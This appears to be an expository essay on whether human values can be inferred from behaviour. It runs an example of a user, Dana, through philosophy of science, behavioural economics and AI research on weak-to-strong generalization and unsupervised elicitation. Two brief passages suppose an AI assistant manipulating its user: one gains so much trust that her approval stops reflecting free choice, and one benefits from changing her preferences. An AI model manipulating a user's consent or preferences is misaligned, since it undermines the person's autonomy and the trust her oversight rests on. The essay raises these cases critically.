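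Medicine has the same gap, since a biopsy result doesn't entail that a surgeon ought to operate without a further assumption, such as "the operation is worth the risk to this patient". But doctors can establish that there is a tumour before they make that assumption. With Dana, an observer who has only her behaviour needs the normative assumption earlier, to decide which of her choices were mistakes.

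Spizzirri considers whether moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, would help. If it were true, correct labels would exist, and the problem would become one of estimating the moral facts. But realists disagree about what those facts are, and nobody knows how to check whether an estimate based on human behaviour is right.

Spizzirri also argues that AI systems can change what value words mean. Suppose designers teach an assistant to get Dana's consent, meaning her explicit approval. If it later wins so much of her trust that she approves whatever it suggests, her approval no longer shows that she decided freely, but it still counts as consent under the original definition. Regular retraining would help, but Spizzirri objects that each update again relies on records of what people did. Spizzirri instead proposes a system whose values keep developing through its dealings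 with people, but leaves open whether anyone can build one.

### Facts need assumptions too

The contrast so far may overstate how well the sciences can test their claims. In the early twentieth century, the physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because any prediction also depends on assumptions about instruments and conditions. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine went further, claiming that people can keep any belief, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs.

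Astronomers have done something like this. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they kept Newton's theory of gravity and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They found that planet, Neptune, in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, they supposed another planet, Vulcan, was responsible, but nobody found it. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

So learning facts requires assumptions as well as observation, just as learning values does. A pathologist reading a biopsy assumes that the stain worked and that nobody swapped the samples. But scientists can often test such assumptions separately. Astronomers who supposed that there was another planet could point a telescope at the place where it should be. Someone who supposes that Dana errs in the evening, and not in the morning when she regrets it, has no comparable way to check this from her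 behaviour.

Quine's argument also suggests that some rival theories of the physical world may fit every possible observation. It makes no practical difference which of those theories is right, but it does make a practical difference which of the rival accounts of Dana is right.

### Values as facts about the mind

Values may themselves be facts. De Font-Reaulx takes them to be psychological facts about how a person would judge outcomes if they encountered them. In one of his examples, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains tuna. An observer who already knows that Ben hates anchovies can conclude that he probably picked up the wrong can.

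On this view, it is artificial to restrict the observer to behaviour. Doctors, for example, don't diagnose tumours from behaviour alone. Evidence from Dana's brain might one day distinguish between two accounts of her, so the claim that no observation could ever do so holds only for observations of behaviour.

Even with such evidence, we would still have the earlier problem of deciding which brain activity counts as wanting something. Dana may also judge at nine o'clock that scrolling is good and at seven the next morning that it was a waste of time. Both judgements are psychological facts, and an assistant that knew both perfectly would still need a reason to act on one rather than the other.

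People also seem to learn about their own values from evidence, as when someone says "I thought I wanted that job, but I was wrong". In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, John Wentworth and David Lorell propose that the brain treats its reward signals, such as feelings of pleasure or disgust, as evidence about what the person values.

We can write this as an ordinary use of Bayes' rule. Suppose Dana thinks it equally likely that she does or doesn't value literary novels. She expects to be bored by one 20% of the time if she does and 80% of the time if she doesn't. She tries one and is bored, so the probability that she values them falls to

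(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 20%

The next morning she comes down with flu. If flu makes people bored 90% of the time whatever they are reading, her boredom was no evidence about novels, and the probability goes back to 50%. People discount their feelings in much the same way. One example, from the discussion of *Reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values*, is someone who is disgusted by eating ant larvae but uses reasoning to overcome the reaction.

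If this is right, people learn about values with the same kind of reasoning they use for facts. Dana can be wrong about what she values, notice it and correct herself. But her calculation relies on the 20% and 80% figures that link boredom to value, and she can't check them by looking at her values directly. Her feelings are just more evidence, like another scan. The sadist shows that the link between feeling and value can fail, since he feels strong reward but refuses to treat it as a guide.

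Wentworth and Lorell also say that values are "fictional" in the way that Harry Potter is. People can learn about Harry Potter and be wrong about him, although he isn't a physical thing and they can see him only through pages or screens. In this comparison, the brain's reward signals are the screen through which people see their values. Many questions about a novel's characters have no answer, such as what they ate on a day the author never describes. Some questions about what Dana wants may have no answer either.

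### Is there a true preference to recover?

Many economists who study irrational behaviour assume that people have true preferences even when their choices are inconsistent. They treat some of the choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences behind them, an approach called preference purification. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges", describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

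Infante and colleagues object that this treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. It uses psychology to explain the person's errors but doesn't explain how the inner agent came to have consistent preferences. In one experiment they discuss, students valued a coffee mug at $7.12 if they already owned it and at $3.12 if they were choosing between the mug and money. In another, workers picked a snack for the following week and were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. The time of day someone chooses seems a poor reason to want a Mars bar next week, but we can't tell from this whether the Mars bar or the apple was the mistake.

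To test the idea of an inner agent, they imagine a man named Joe who takes either cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is more prominent. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, information, reasoning power and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but this may not settle his choice if nothing determines how to weigh health against enjoyment. He would then make no error of reasoning by taking whichever item is more prominent, as Joe does. If one insists that a rational person must have a preference between any two options, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, and we would learn nothing from it about what Joe had wanted all along.

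Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. Energy companies sell identical electricity at different prices, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest tariff. The tariffs can be ranked without relying on anyone's judgement, so the bill can confirm a mistaken choice as a biopsy can confirm a mistaken diagnosis. They see no obvious equivalent of the bill for the mug or the snacks.

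Their argument shows that removing errors may not leave a complete set of preferences, but it doesn't rule out stable preferences in some cases. They allow that a two-part model of the mind may suit drug users who repeatedly try to quit and fail. If Dana keeps deleting the app and reinstalling it, a model with an impulsive self and a considered self may describe her well. If she just picks up the phone or the book, whichever is nearer, and doesn't mind, she is more like Joe.

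*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends preference purification without assuming an inner agent. It relies on structural rationality, which is about whether a person's attitudes fit together, so an economist would need only an external standard of coherence. This answers the psychological objection, but preferences can usually be made coherent in more than one way. The students' valuations would fit together at $7.12, at $3.12 or at any price in between.

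Data on people's choices can mislead when they have no preference. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) points out that behaviour rarely shows whether a person finds two options equally good, can't compare them, or is unsure about them. Suppose Dana splits her evenings equally between visiting her mother and practising the piano. If the two were exactly equal to her, a small bonus for visiting, such as a free bus ticket, should lead her to choose the visits. If the bonus changes nothing, she may be unable to compare the two, or she may not yet know which she prefers. A Boltzmann model would represent all three cases as two options of equal value.

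Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong place to start, because people construct them from reasons and values. In their model, a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those standards against each other as far as they can, and then decides. Suppose Dana rates reading 8 for learning and 1 for friendship, and scrolling 2 for learning and 6 for friendship. With equal weights, reading wins by 9 to 8. In a week when a friend is unhappy, she gives friendship 1.5 times as much weight, and her preference reverses even though her ratings stay the same, with scrolling winning by 11 to 9.5.

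An observer looking for one fixed preference would treat the reversal as noise. Her evaluations and weights are steadier, but inferring them involves more unknowns. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that decisions alone may contain too little information, and suggest incorporating what language models have learned about words like "helpful" into structured models of human choice.

### Current, informed and reflective preferences

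Even if Dana has definite preferences, an assistant could aim at more than one version of them. Suppose at nine o'clock she wants to scroll, because she expects the rest of her novel to be as dull as the start. In fact the next chapter is gripping, and she would read it if she knew. If she spent a month thinking about her evenings, she would decide to phone her sister instead.

| Target | What the assistant would help her do | How to check an estimate | What someone has to decide first |
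|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | Scroll | Ask her or watch her now | Whether preferences based on false beliefs count |
| Informed preferences | Read | Tell her about the chapter and see what she does | Which facts she needs to know |
| Reflective preferences | Phone her sister | Give her a month to think, if she is willing | What kind of reflection counts |

Current preferences are the easiest to observe, but a system that serves them may gain by changing them. Informed preferences are a better target when the problem is false beliefs, and the assistant can often make Dana's current preferences informed by telling her what it knows. Reflective preferences come closest to what many people mean by their values, but they are the hardest to check, because a month of thought might change what Dana wants rather than reveal what she wanted all along.

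Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that appealing to informed preferences doesn't determine which preferences should count when a person's values change. Someone may practise an art form in order to appreciate it, or adopt a new way of life, and end up with preferences that are no better informed than the old ones. Adding up the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves would still require someone to choose a weight for each self.

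They propose that an AI system should instead meet the standards that suit its role. They argue that RLHF already works partly this way, because raters usually judge whether a response is helpful or harmless rather than report what they want for themselves. A good assistant would admit when it is unsure what Dana prefers. If she faced a hard choice, such as whether to leave a democracy where she risks poverty for a richer country without political freedom, it would inform her without pretending to know which is better. It would also let her values change without manipulating them.

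This makes some of the inference unnecessary. An assistant that tells Dana about the next chapter and leaves the decision to her doesn't need to know how much she values reading. But the standards also have to come from somewhere. Suppose Dana asks the assistant in the afternoon to hold her messages, then demands them at nine. People may disagree about whether a good assistant would hand them over. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society has to settle such standards collectively. That would at least make the normative assumption public.

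### Experiments without correct labels

AI researchers also lack correct labels when a task is too difficult for people to judge. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI by using a weak language model in place of the human judge. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those flawed labels. They measured the result by

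performance gap recovered = (large model's score − small model's score) / (ceiling − small model's score)

where the ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct labels. If the small model scores 60%, the large one 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the large model has recovered half of the gap.

When GPT-4 was trained on a GPT-2-level model's labels for language tasks, it typically closed about half of the performance gap between the two models. It closed nearly 80% when the training also encouraged confident predictions. It closed much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, the task closest to learning values.

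Burns and colleagues could calculate these figures only because they had correct labels and held them back from the large model. They note that such labels will not exist for tasks that people can't evaluate. No agreed labels exist even now for what Dana values, so neither a ceiling nor a score can be calculated. The approach also assumes that the large model has already learned the relevant information and that weak labels only have to draw it out. That is plausible for judging whether a program works, but a model may have learned a great deal about people in general without learning what one person wants.

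Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) later removed outside labels from the training altogether. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, they had a model search for a set of labels in which it could predict each label from the others, with a penalty for contradictions such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". On mathematics and common misconceptions, training on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones. For judging which of two responses was more helpful and harmless, it worked better than training on labels from individual crowdworkers. But they scored that last task against the majority vote of four people, so a "correct" answer was one that most of them chose.

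Wen and colleagues also invented a personal taste for poems that mention the sun and tested whether the method could recover it. As they expected, it did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. For the same reason, the method would fail to recover any preferences specific to Dana.

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes other methods that reward a model for being confident or treat its most frequent answer as correct. These methods can strengthen an answer the model already favours, but they would not remove a bias shared by all its answers.

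Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several methods of this kind under harder conditions. In one test, the methods had to judge whether public statements were factually correct, but most sorted the statements by political leaning instead. No method performed reliably under any of the harder conditions. The researchers still needed correct labels to score the methods. For some methods, they also needed the labels to decide which end of the scale meant "true", because splitting statements into two opposed groups doesn't show which group is true. Reversing the signs of Dana's rewards and planner creates the same ambiguity.

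In another test, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to be done, which have no correct label. A good method would score the solutions confidently as right or wrong and give the political claims scores in between. To do well on the political claims, a method therefore had to identify them as having no agreed answer, but did not have to supply one.
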